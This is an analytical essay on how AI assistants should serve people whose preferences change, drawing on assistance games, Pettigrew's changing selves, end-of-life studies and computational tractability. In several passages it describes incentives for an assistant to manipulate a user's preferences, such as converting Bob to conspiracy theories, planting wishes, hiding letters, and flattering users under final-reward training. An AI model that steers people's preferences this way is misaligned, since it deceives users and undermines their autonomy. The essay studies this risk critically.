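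Suppose Ruth knows that a Saturday swim is worth 5 to her. A boatyard workshop would be worth 8 on average, but her first visit falls on a bad day and is worth 2. If she always suggests the option with the best record so far, she will never suggest the workshop again, and an assistant that books her most frequent suggestion will never book it either. Chan and colleagues proved that such a pair can get stuck permanently on a worse option. They also proved that an assistant can avoid this if the person most often suggests the option with the best record. The assistant books every option from time to time, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise books the person's most frequent suggestion. In the long run, the average regret per round falls to zero.

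A person who learns badly alone can be easy to help. One simple strategy is to repeat an arm after a good result and switch at random after a bad one. People who do this on their own never settle on the best arm. But if every reward is either good or bad, the assistant can infer the last reward from each suggestion and do the learning for them. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

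One simulated person chose the arm with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise picked at random. An assistant with the correct model of this person increased the total reward by 2.13, while one that wrongly assumed the person already knew the best arm reduced it by 3.95. In another version, the assistant had to choose between acting and watching. It learned to try out arms so that the person could form an estimate, then watch what the person chose, and finally settle on one arm.

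All the people in these experiments were simple programs, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real learners. The model also covers only updates, in which the person discovers values that were fixed before the first round, like the taste of durian. Suppose instead that whichever craft Ruth practises for a year comes to be worth 8 to her, while the other stays at 5. The assistant's first booking then determines whether she comes to prefer boatbuilding or pottery. Both give her the same reward in the end, so the assistant can't use regret to choose between them.

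### Assistants that help people work out what they want

Research in 2026 has begun to train and test language models on people who cannot yet say what they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) divides a product's features into three groups according to what a shopper needs before forming a preference. For some features, such as price, a question is enough. For others, the shopper needs to see examples, and for the rest, the shopper needs an explanation. In a study of 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, no participant could answer directly about all ten features. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75 percent of the time after an explanation. But a participant who stated a preference after seeing three necklines might have stated a different one after seeing three others.

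Saracay and colleagues tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users of this kind. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had the user's full preferences at the start. When it had to help the user develop them in conversation, the user picked the right item only 27.6 percent of the time. The models asked many questions but almost never explained a technical feature. Newer models may do better, but asking about a feature will still not help a user who has never heard of it.

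In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to give this kind of help with writing and drawing. Each simulated user has a tree of wishes running from vague to specific, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat", and can mention only the wishes they have discovered so far. The model earns a point whenever its question or draft brings out another. On creative writing, the best version of one model brought out 45.2 percent of the wishes that counted towards the score, compared with 39.0 percent for the same model with only an instruction to help users explore. In a study with 75 real writers, 84 percent of those using a trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the untrained model, a difference of one person in groups of about 25. The writers seemed to keep the preferences they formed, since only four of the 75 conversations contained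 a real reversal, but most conversations lasted only minutes.

*AcCoRD* (2026), another test of assistants, includes "triggered" preferences, which a user forms only when the assistant mentions something new. For example, a runner who has never heard of shoes with carbon-fibre plates may want them as soon as the assistant describes them. The assistant cannot elicit such a preference by asking direct questions.

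In both the shopping and writing simulations, the right preference exists before the conversation starts, because the researchers need it to score the models. Saracay and colleagues give each simulated shopper a hidden target item, and Kim and colleagues take each tree of wishes from a finished story, article or drawing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model people discovering their wishes rather than constructing them, and that an assistant would have more influence over people who construct them. Their simulated users can adopt only wishes already in the tree, but a real user might adopt whatever the assistant suggested. A training method that awarded a point for every new wish would then reward the assistant for planting wishes.

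### When the question shapes the answer

If a person has not yet formed a preference, an assistant might aim to satisfy whichever one they end up with. This gives it a reason to influence which preference they form. Suppose Ruth could come to want either a boat of her own design, which the assistant could help her finish with probability 0.6, or a boat from a kit, which she would finish with probability 0.95. If the assistant counts only whether she gets what she ends up wanting, it should encourage her to want the kit.

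The assistant would still influence Ruth's preferences if it stayed silent. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that an assistant that doesn't ask has to rely on its own assumptions, which can include stereotypes. If Ruth's assistant never mentions the coast, she may form preferences only among office jobs.

A better aim is to find out how much Ruth's answer depends on how the assistant asks. Suppose she would choose the coast with probability 0.7 if the assistant described the boatyard first, and 0.4 if it described her father's week first. Picking the order at random would make the probability 0.55, but her answer would still depend on the order. The assistant could instead ask her using each order, some days apart, and act only if her answer stays the same. If it changes, the assistant should tell her, since that may be the most useful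 thing it has learned. Asking twice would take too long for a minor choice like which sweater to buy, but it is practical for a decision about how she will live.

Russell similarly proposes relying on processes of preference change that people find acceptable. He calls a process "preference-neutral" if the person does not expect it to push their preferences in any particular direction, and gives travel and quiet reflection as examples. The month by the sea might qualify if Ruth also spent a month living closer to her father's routine. However, if an assistant can predict which way each experience will push her preferences, even when she cannot, it would have to judge neutrality by its own forecasts and share them with her.

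Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that because preferences shift with time and context, a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to match one person's preferences. Such standards could forbid the assistant from exploiting the order of its questions even where Ruth has no preference that this would violate. A defender of Russell's definition can answer that complete futures include how Ruth came to want what she wants, so she can rank futures in which she is manipulated lower. That answer works if she already cares how she forms her preferences. If she has never thought about it, the assistant needs some standard from outside her ranking before it asks her the first question.

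## Which of a person's changing rankings an assistant should serve

Suppose Ruth has a ranking of her possible futures, formed in a way that nobody objects to. In ten years she may have a different one. In *If We Succeed*, Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, and leaves the question open.

Philosophers call a person at one time, with the preferences they hold then, a self. It might seem that ranking complete futures makes Russell's question unnecessary, since a complete future already includes the older Ruth and how content she is. But the older Ruth has a ranking too, and it covers the same futures, including the years when she was young. The present Ruth likewise has views about how she should be living in 2035. Suppose their ratings are as follows, with future A on the coast and future B near her father:

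| | A (coast) | B (near her father) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 8 | 4 |
| Ruth after ten years on the coast | 3 | 5 |
| Ruth after ten years near her father | 2 | 6 |

The present Ruth would choose the coast, but both older Ruths would choose her father. More detailed films might not end the disagreement. Even if the film of life on the coast shows the present Ruth that she will regret moving, she may still rate that life at 8 because she thinks her older self has simply become timid.

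### Choosing one self

An assistant could serve Ruth's present self, since she is the one giving the instructions, and help her move. But Russell points out that it is hard to explain how a change of preferences could be rational, because it makes a person's future self less likely to satisfy their present preferences. An assistant that served only the present Ruth would therefore have a reason to stop her preferences from changing, perhaps by discouraging visits from her father. Serving only the present self is even less plausible as a rule for children, who have to acquire most of their preferences.

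"Present" is also ambiguous. If it means the day Ruth first switched the assistant on, the assistant will keep serving her original ranking even after she changes her mind. If it means the current day, the assistant will sign a lease on the coast this year and start looking for a way out of it when her ranking changes, so it could pay for two moves without completing either plan.

Another rule gives each self authority over its own time, so that the Ruth of 2035 decides how she lives in 2035. Few friends would hold Ruth at forty to what she wanted at thirty. But she has to choose between A and B now, and her choice affects what her older self will want. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they don't, so their later self will wish they had chosen differently either way.

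Bykvist concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. In Ruth's case, this excludes the 5 and the 2 in the table. The remaining scores from her older selves are a 3 for the coast, from the Ruth who lives there, and a 6 for staying, from the Ruth who stays. A rule that counted only these two scores would favor staying near her father.

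The final self has the most experience, which is a reason to let it judge the whole life, but a choice may itself have caused the final self to approve of it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people (steer them without forbidding anything) if those people would judge the nudge to be good. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reports a problem that L. A. Paul and Sunstein found with this test. When a nudge leads people to a transformative experience, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed their values. A final self can also care as little about past misery as Kahneman's remembering self does.

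Requiring all of Ruth's selves to agree avoids picking one. They might all agree that she should not take the office job in the capital, but they disagree about A and B, so what happens depends on the default. If she stays near her father unless someone acts, the older selves veto the move. If she has already signed the lease, the present self vetoes cancelling it.

### Weighing the selves against each other

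Pettigrew came to this problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes treating himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) develops the idea into a theory in which a person maximizes a weighted average of their selves' utilities. A University of Bristol description of the project compares this to combining many climate scientists' judgments into one estimate of future sea level.

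Let w be the weight of the older self who would live the future in question, and 1 − w the weight of Ruth now. Then

value of A = 8(1 − w) + 3w = 8 − 5w

value of B = 4(1 − w) + 6w = 4 + 2w

The two are equal when w is 4/7, or about 0.57. Ruth should move to the coast if w is lower and stay near her father if it is higher.

The calculation assumes that the selves share a scale, which is the same difficulty as in averaging Ruth's craft-weighted and family-weighted utilities. Nothing she does at forty would show that a 6 means as much to her as it did at thirty. Doubling the older selves' numbers leaves their choices unchanged, but A is now worth 8 − 2w and B is worth 4 + 8w, so the calculation switches from A to B at w = 0.4. Memory may help, since a person can recall how badly they wanted something ten years ago. But they judge that memory by their present values, and memory can't help with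 comparisons to future selves.

Choosing the weights is even harder. Suppose Ruth will keep her present outlook for three years and then hold the older one for 27. If every year counts equally, the older outlook gets 90 percent of the weight and she should stay. If each year counts 10 percent less than the one before, it gets about 72 percent and she should still stay. If each year counts 25 percent less, it gets only about 42 percent and she should go. If Ruth chooses the discount now, her present preferences may decide the matter after all. An assistant that chose it for her would be making a large decision about her life through what looks like a technical setting.

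Even so, the average has an advantage over the simpler rules because it makes the disagreement explicit. The assistant can tell Ruth that the move makes sense only if her older self gets less than 57 percent of the weight. She may find that easier to think about than the general question of whose preferences matter.

### Holding a later self to an earlier wish

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. An assistant that served only his self of the moment would untie him when he begged, and he would die. Ulysses wants to stay tied during the song both before and after it, and the self who wants to be free lasts only a few minutes, so almost any reasonable weighting of these selves would keep him tied.

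*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a less clear case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. She may, like Ulysses, have a craving she foresaw, or she may have reconsidered and decided that she would rather enjoy her meals.

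In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) notes that changes in values can be sudden or gradual, brief or lasting, and can come from outside or from within. These differences seem relevant to Alice. Her assistant could agree to drop the instruction if she still wants it dropped the next day, because most cravings, unlike most changes of mind, pass overnight. If she has really changed, the delay would affect one meal, but waiting would be a poor method for anything urgent.

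Desires that a person has lost are a different matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later lost the desire. In the example, he is now older and has no wish to write poems. Most people would say that he has no reason to write any, although his earlier desire was strong and explicitly covered this situation. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, gives past desires a larger role, describing a most prudent life as one in which the person always acted to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires.

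Parfit's case is a serious problem for the view that an assistant should add up satisfied preferences over a whole life. It implies that twenty years of wanting to be a poet could outweigh five years of no longer caring about it. A defender can give past selves very little weight, but then has to explain why promises to the dead, or a patient's written wishes, deserve so much more.

### What patients want near the end of life

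In an advance directive, someone states which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. This gives an earlier self authority over a later one. A patient who can still decide may normally overrule the directive, so the disputes concern patients who can't. In 1993 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow a patient's earlier refusal of treatment even if the patient now has dementia and seems content, because the earlier self could judge what made their life as a whole good. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that the contented patient has interests now, and that the earlier self may have misjudged what the illness would be like.

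Russell says that preferences about the end of life often change dramatically. Two systematic reviews seem at first to disagree on this. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally more stable among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without serious illness. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference.

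Much of the difference probably comes from how the reviewers and researchers counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any time, and when a study gave several figures, they used the highest. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional interview. Even if few patients change between any two successive interviews, many can change at least once over a long series. If 15 percent changed their answer between each interview and the next, regardless of whether they had changed before, 15 percent would have changed at least once by the second interview and 62 percent by the seventh.

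The reviews support the claim that patients' wishes change often, at least when researchers follow patients closely, but not that they change dramatically, because a patient who once moved from wanting to die at home to wanting to die in a hospice counts the same as one who gave up all treatment. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, describe the people whose wishes change as "a significant minority" and note that researchers know little about why. Some aims seem steadier than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a 24-week study of frail older people, 61 percent gave a stable rating to the importance of extending life, while at least 80 percent did so for each of five other aims, such as being comfortable and remaining independent.

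The causes of these changes matter more to an assistant than how often they occur. Murali and colleagues found that changes were associated with patients' health, their emotions and how well they understood their prognosis. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. Such a patient needs accurate information before anyone decides which preferences to serve. Someone who refuses treatment during a spell of hopelessness may need time. The assistant faces a real conflict between earlier and later preferences only when the patient understands the facts and the mood has passed.

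People may also be poor judges of lives they have not lived. According to *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a systematic review, most older patients with several illnesses would accept particular life-sustaining treatments in their actual condition, but fewer would if they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. The comparison does not follow the same people into the worse condition, so it can't show that they would change their minds. It is still a reason to be careful with a refusal someone wrote while healthy. In the review, Murali and colleagues conclude that care planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise, instead of relying on old documents. That is good advice for an assistant as long as the patient can speak, but afterwards the document may be the best evidence of what the patient would want.

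### When the assistant can change the ranking

Choosing which of a person's rankings to serve is harder when the assistant's own actions affect how those rankings change. Russell warns that a machine could gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In *Human Compatible*, he claims that social media algorithms already do something similar. Their designers set them to maximize clicks, and an algorithm can get more clicks by making users more predictable, for example by moving them towards extreme political views.

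Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, built a formal model of the problem. It extends the usual model of states, actions and rewards with a set Θ of "cognitive states", each of which includes whatever affects the person's evaluations at a given time, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a will take the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can evaluate any step, including steps taken while the person was in another cognitive state. In the original assistance game θ was fixed and the assistant had only to discover it. Here the assistant may know everything about Θ and still not know which R_θ to maximize. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every cognitive state the person could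 reach.

Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal when the assistant stops. The rewards for one step are:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the assistant adds up the rewards Bob would give at each moment. Over two steps, showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so the assistant converts him, since he objects only at the first step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases with two reward functions. If the average reward after influencing the person is higher than the best average available without influencing them, an assistant that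 plans far enough ahead will influence them.

Shorter plans are not a complete remedy. Clickbait pleases a user immediately but damages their trust later. An assistant that looks only one step ahead will therefore use it, though one that looks further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean to serve a person whose preferences change:

| Notion | Preferences that judge each step | Main problem |
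|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Favours creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock them in, or make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would probably have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping the person improve on that course, and can still allow harmful influence |
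| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, ignoring all later steps | Limits what the assistant can do, and some influence pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each of which must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

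Real-time reward corresponds to the self at the time, final reward to the final self, and initial reward to the present self. ParetoUD is a form of unanimity with inaction as the default. Among the plans that pass its test, it picks one for which any alternative that is better for some selves is worse for others.

Under initial reward, an assistant gains nothing by changing a person's preferences, because it judges outcomes only by the preferences they started with. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep him one. It can also push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial wish encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him writing poetry, even though he now rates every step at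 −10.

ParetoUD prevents both outcomes, but it also blocks useful help. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to do it again whenever she is tired. But because she prefers inaction to the nudge while she is tired, ParetoUD requires the trainer to leave her alone.

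Diana's rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's. If the right answers are to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no formula that uses only this structure can give both. Complete futures would include facts that the model omits, such as that the conspiracy theories are false, and a rule could use those facts to treat the two cases differently. But Bob the conspiracy theorist would look at the same complete future and say that he had finally learned the truth, so the added detail does not determine which of a person's selves should write the rule.

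A reward that can depend on the full history can reproduce any scoring of whole histories, and Carroll and colleagues show that this is still true when the histories include the person's changing cognitive states. A single ranking of complete futures can therefore express any answer to Russell's question about 2022 and 2035, so adopting such a ranking does not answer the question.

Pettigrew's weighted average can create the same incentive, though it is not among the eight notions. With w at 0.6, the coast is worth 5.0 to Ruth and her father's town is worth 5.2. If the assistant could persuade the older Ruth on the coast to rate her life at 4 instead of 3, the coast would be worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6. The assistant would then favour the move together with some persuasion, which might mean introducing her to other boatbuilders or hiding her father's letters.

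All these examples are small, and the model assumes the assistant knows every reward function and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. The examples prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even without uncertainty. They also think common training methods resemble some of the flawed notions. Recommender systems that maximize engagement are close to real-time reward. Training a language model on people's judgments of its finished answers is close to final reward, which may help explain why such models flatter their users. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences change.

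Later work has mostly confirmed the difficulty and shifted its focus to how preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that judging a system by whether it satisfies expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects people's agency or shapes what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, and quotes Kanwal and Tran's proposal to treat alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences".

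### Preferences about how preferences change

Russell's proposal to rely on acceptable processes of change depends on which influences Ruth approves of. She might accept that living by the sea, talking with friends or reading widely could change what she wants, but reject flattery and hidden persuasion. Philosophers call such preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences. They can distinguish cases that looked identical, since Diana could tell her trainer on a calm morning that it may nudge her when she is tired, while Bob could tell his assistant never to convert him. Carroll and colleagues list the lack of explicit meta-preferences as a limitation of their model, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

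The proposal also fits how people judge ordinary influence. A student whose politics change after a year of honest argument has no grounds for complaint against the teacher, even if the student's younger self would have been appalled. Causing the same change through a year of doctored news would be a serious wrong. The earlier and later selves disagree about politics in both cases, but the change came about differently.

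This test requires knowing the process behind a change, and the evidence is often ambiguous. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined how people's moral judgments shifted over repeated sessions. Two groups came to rely on fewer features of the cases, but the judgments alone do not show why. They may have been taking shortcuts, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier, more careful answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better.

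Meta-preferences can change too, which makes the problem harder. Bob now wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want it always to show them, even if he later stopped believing them. To choose between these meta-preferences, the assistant would need to know which processes may change a person's views about acceptable processes. Views about that can change as well, so the question of which self to serve recurs at each level.

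*Models of preferences in distant situations* describes a choice between relying on the preferences a person would have later, which the assistant can steer, and relying on the person's present meta-preferences, which can end up holding their later self to rules that self rejects.

One way to stop the regress is to begin with the standards Ruth has today and let them change only through processes those standards already permit, much as a constitution sets out how to amend itself. This blocks the sudden conversions, but a long series of permitted steps could still leave her with standards she would now find horrifying. She might let the assistant choose her reading, later let it choose her company, and after some years approve of almost anything it did. The result also depends on which standards she starts with. Someone who grew up in a cult may sincerely approve of its methods, and an assistant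 that began from those standards would help keep them there.

Another way is to look for processes that all of a person's likely selves would accept or reject. Those selves probably agree more about processes than about how to live. Ruth at thirty and Ruth at forty rank the coast and her father differently, but both would condemn an assistant that lied to her about the boatyard or hid her father's letters. An assistant can rule out those methods without choosing between her two rankings. It would need other grounds to rule them out with someone like the converted Bob, who might welcome a lie that kept him converted. And an honest assistant still has to decide which of Ruth's rankings to follow when it signs the lease.

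## Whether anyone could rank so many futures

Whichever of Ruth's rankings the assistant follows, the ranking has to cover more futures than anyone could think about. If she makes one choice a month for forty years, with ten options each time, her 480 choices allow 10⁴⁸⁰ possible futures, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This count leaves out luck, other people's decisions and everything that happens after the forty years.

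It seems to follow that nobody could have a preference ordering over complete futures. But the objection runs together four tasks:

- imagining a future in enough detail to have a view about it
- storing a ranking
- comparing two given futures
- finding the best future

No brain or computer could store a ranking of 10⁴⁸⁰ futures as a list, but comparing two of them might still be possible. People can tell which of two ten-digit numbers is larger by applying a short rule, without having memorized the order of ten billion numbers.

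Imagining a future is hard for a different reason. A string of 480 digits can record which option Ruth took each month, but it doesn't show what her life would be like. Russell's films would show that, but two films of forty years each would take eighty years to watch. In practice, she has to compare summaries, and whoever writes them decides what to leave out.

### Rules that replace the list

The simplest rule gives each option in each month a number and adds them up:

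u(future) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u₄₈₀(x₄₈₀)

Here xₜ is the option Ruth takes in month t. With ten options in each of 480 months, 4,800 numbers describe the whole ranking. To compare two futures, the assistant adds up 480 numbers for each. To find the best future, it picks the option with the highest number in each month.

This rule requires separability, meaning that what she does in one month can't change the value of another, which the dinner experiments put in doubt. The second month of a woodwork course must add the same amount whether or not she took the first, and an April at home must be worth the same whether or not she sold her flat in March. The arithmetic also assumes that she has the same ten options every month, whatever she has done before.

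A longer rule can allow for some interaction between months. If only neighbouring months affect each other, the assistant needs 100 numbers for each of 479 pairs of months, one for each combination. If any two months can affect each other, it needs 100 numbers for each of 114,960 pairs.

| | A list of futures | Months count separately | Neighbouring months interact | Any two months interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
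| Numbers to store | 10⁴⁸⁰ | 4,800 | 47,900 | About 11.5 million |
| Comparing two given futures | Look up two entries | Add 480 numbers for each | Add 479 numbers for each | Add 114,960 numbers for each |
| Finding the best future | Search the whole list | Pick the highest of ten, 480 times | Work through the numbers once, month by month | Probably no fast method that always works |

In the last column, finding the best plan is hard even though comparing plans is easy. Suppose Ruth only wants certain pairs of months to have different activities. Anyone can check a finished plan by counting the pairs that break this rule. But finding a plan with no such pairs is the same problem as colouring the points of a network with ten colours so that no two linked points match. Computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of this problem.

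Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another compact form, the conditional preference network (CP-net), which allows gaps in the ranking. For each feature of a future, a CP-net records which option the person prefers given a few other features, all else being equal. Ruth's might record that on the coast she prefers boatbuilding to office work, but near her father she prefers office work. If her preferences in each month depend only on the month before, the CP-net consists of 4,791 rankings of ten options each.

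With such a net, the assistant can easily find a best future by settling the first month, then the second given the first, and so on. Comparing two given futures can be much harder. If one has a better June and the other a better July, the net may not rank them. To show that one future is better, the assistant has to find a series of single changes, each an improvement, that turns the other future into it. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues, who developed CP-nets, showed that this search can be intractable.

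The number of questions the assistant must ask grows with the size of the rule. Sorting ten options by comparing them two at a time can take 22 questions. If months are independent, sorting the options in all 480 takes up to 10,560 questions, or 176 hours at one a minute. If preferences in each month depend on the month before, the total is about 105,000, and if they depend on the two months before, about a million. These answers give only the order within each month, so the assistant would have to ask more questions to learn how much worse a June Ruth would accept for a better July. It could avoid nearly all this work by assuming that each of the ten options is worth the same in every month, because it would then need only ten numbers. But that would be a guess about Ruth, and she might never notice that the assistant had made it.

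### Small worlds

Savage recognized this problem in his 1954 book, where he derived probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts. Taken literally, his theory asks a person to choose one plan for their whole life at the start. He accepted that this is far beyond human ability, since nobody can even play chess by choosing a complete plan before the first move. He proposed that people apply the theory to "small worlds", simplified problems that ignore most of the differences between possible situations. Results that count as final in a small world are really lotteries over complete futures, like the apprenticeship.

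A small problem is useful only if its answer agrees with the answer to the large one. Suppose Ruth compares two flats by their views and rents and scores them 6 and 5. The second flat is next to a railway station, so her father could visit by himself, which is worth 3 points to her. Once she includes the visits, the second flat scores 8 and becomes the better choice. But to be sure that nothing else she left out would change the answer, she would have to solve the large problem, which the small one was meant to let her avoid.

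Savage also found that a small problem can satisfy all his conditions for consistent choice and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose Ruth thinks the boatyard is equally likely to stay open or to close. A boat would be worth 8 to her if the yard stays open, but only 4 if it closes, because then she would have nowhere to repair it. A ticket for a boat if the yard stays open is therefore worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, and a ticket for a boat if it closes is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. An assistant that treats "Ruth has a boat" as a single outcome with a single value will conclude, because the first ticket is worth twice as much, that she thinks the yard has a two-thirds chance of staying open. Her choices between such tickets would be perfectly consistent, so the assistant could not detect the mistake from them. Savage thought that people would seldom be misled in this way, but he could not find a practical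 test for the error.

If each month contributes independently to the value of a future, one-month problems always give the same answer as the large one. The independence assumption that keeps the ranking short therefore also makes small worlds safe to use. If months interact, a small problem has to include everything that interacts strongly with the choice, and the assistant can't tell what to include without already knowing a good deal about Ruth's preferences.

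### Which preferences allow tractable choice

*The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) discusses the idea that human mental capacities are limited to what a mind can compute with realistic resources. Computer scientists usually call a task tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its description. A looser version of the thesis allows the time to grow much faster with one particular quantity, as long as that quantity stays small. For example, if each month of Ruth's life interacts only with the k months before it, finding the best future takes about 480 × 10ᵏ⁺¹ steps, which is 48,000 when k is 1 and 4.8 trillion when k is 9.

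The evidence does not settle which version is right. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases where the strict version fails and the looser one fits. In one case of social reasoning, what people found difficult did not match what is computationally difficult.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, works out which preferences a person could act on within such limits. The person faces many decisions at once, each with its own short list of gambles, and wants the combination with the highest expected utility. Ruth's 480 lists have only 4,800 entries in total but allow 10⁴⁸⁰ combinations.

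Camara first considers people who treat the decisions as interchangeable, as an investor does when she values a dollar from one share the same as a dollar from another. For them, maximizing expected utility is intractable unless the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. The proof relies on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. An investor who cares only about total income can choose tractably only if she is neutral about risk. If she is cautious, the value of each share depends on whether it pays out when the others fail, so she can't choose them one at a time.

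When the decisions are not interchangeable, choice can be tractable even if some of them interact. Camara draws a network with a point for each decision, and links two points unless the utility function splits into two parts, each of which leaves out one of the two decisions. Under a stronger conjecture, choice is tractable exactly when this network is sparse enough. (The precise condition, Hadwiger separability, is that the size of the largest fully linked network obtainable by merging neighbouring points grows at most logarithmically with the number of decisions.) Camara's example is a consumer choosing a place to live, sunscreen and winter coats. The place affects how useful each product is, but neither product affects how useful the other is, so the consumer can work out the best purchases for each place and then choose the place. Ruth could likewise plan a life on the coast and a life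 near her father separately before choosing between them, if her other decisions interact little once she has fixed the place.

Camara also shows that someone with limited time may do better by giving up consistency. For many objectives, quick methods can guarantee at least half of the best possible result, but the resulting choices do not maximize the expected value of any utility function. Quick choices that do maximize some utility function cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best result. This is a problem for an assistant that infers utilities from behaviour. If Ruth uses sensible shortcuts, her choices may not fit any utility function, even if she has a clear objective.

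*Tractable Choice*, a later summary by Camara, answers two objections. One is that people are not Turing machines, the abstract computers used in such proofs. Camara replies that this doesn't matter, because anyone who could make the intractable choices could also solve problems that computer scientists consider fundamentally hard. The other objection is that the proofs concern worst cases. If a method takes a minute in 99 percent of cases and a year in the rest, a sensible person would stop after a minute and settle for a reasonable choice. Camara agrees, but points out that this person no longer maximizes expected utility, which requires the best choice every time.

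That seems right as a point about the theory, but an assistant that found the best plan 99 percent of the time would be very useful. The theorems also restrict a person's choices across all possible menus, not the choice from any single menu, and Ruth has only one life to plan. They barely apply to comparing two given futures, because an assistant that knows the utility function can quickly calculate the value of each.

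Comparisons can also be hard because of how the options differ. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, propose that two options are easier to compare when they share more features, or when one is close to being better in every respect. Their measures of difficulty predict people's errors and inconsistencies in experiments. By this standard, life on the coast and life in her father's town are hard to compare, because they have little in common and each is much better in some respects. Bossaerts, in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, says two decades of research show that people lack the time or mental capacity to fully resolve computationally hard problems, and do not handle the remaining uncertainty as decision theory prescribes.

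### Futures without an end

Russell allows preferences to reach arbitrarily far into the future. If futures never end, some rankings exist that nobody can write down. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, considers endless sequences of periods, each with a utility between 0 and 1, and asks for a ranking that meets these conditions:

- It is complete and transitive.
- Rearranging finitely many periods makes no difference.
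- If one future is better than another in every period, it ranks higher.

Zame is mainly concerned with fairness between generations, but notes that the same conditions describe one perfectly patient person. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist, using the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians select one item from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for the selection. Zame proved that the axioms behind almost all of economics and classical analysis are too weak to show that such a ranking exists. Even with the axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it meets the conditions. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra had already shown that no utility function can represent such a ranking, so an assistance game could not use one.

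Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar result even when every period is either good or bad. A future must rank higher than another if it is better in infinitely many periods and worse in none. Patient rankings that meet this condition and compare every pair of futures are known to exist, but none can be described explicitly.

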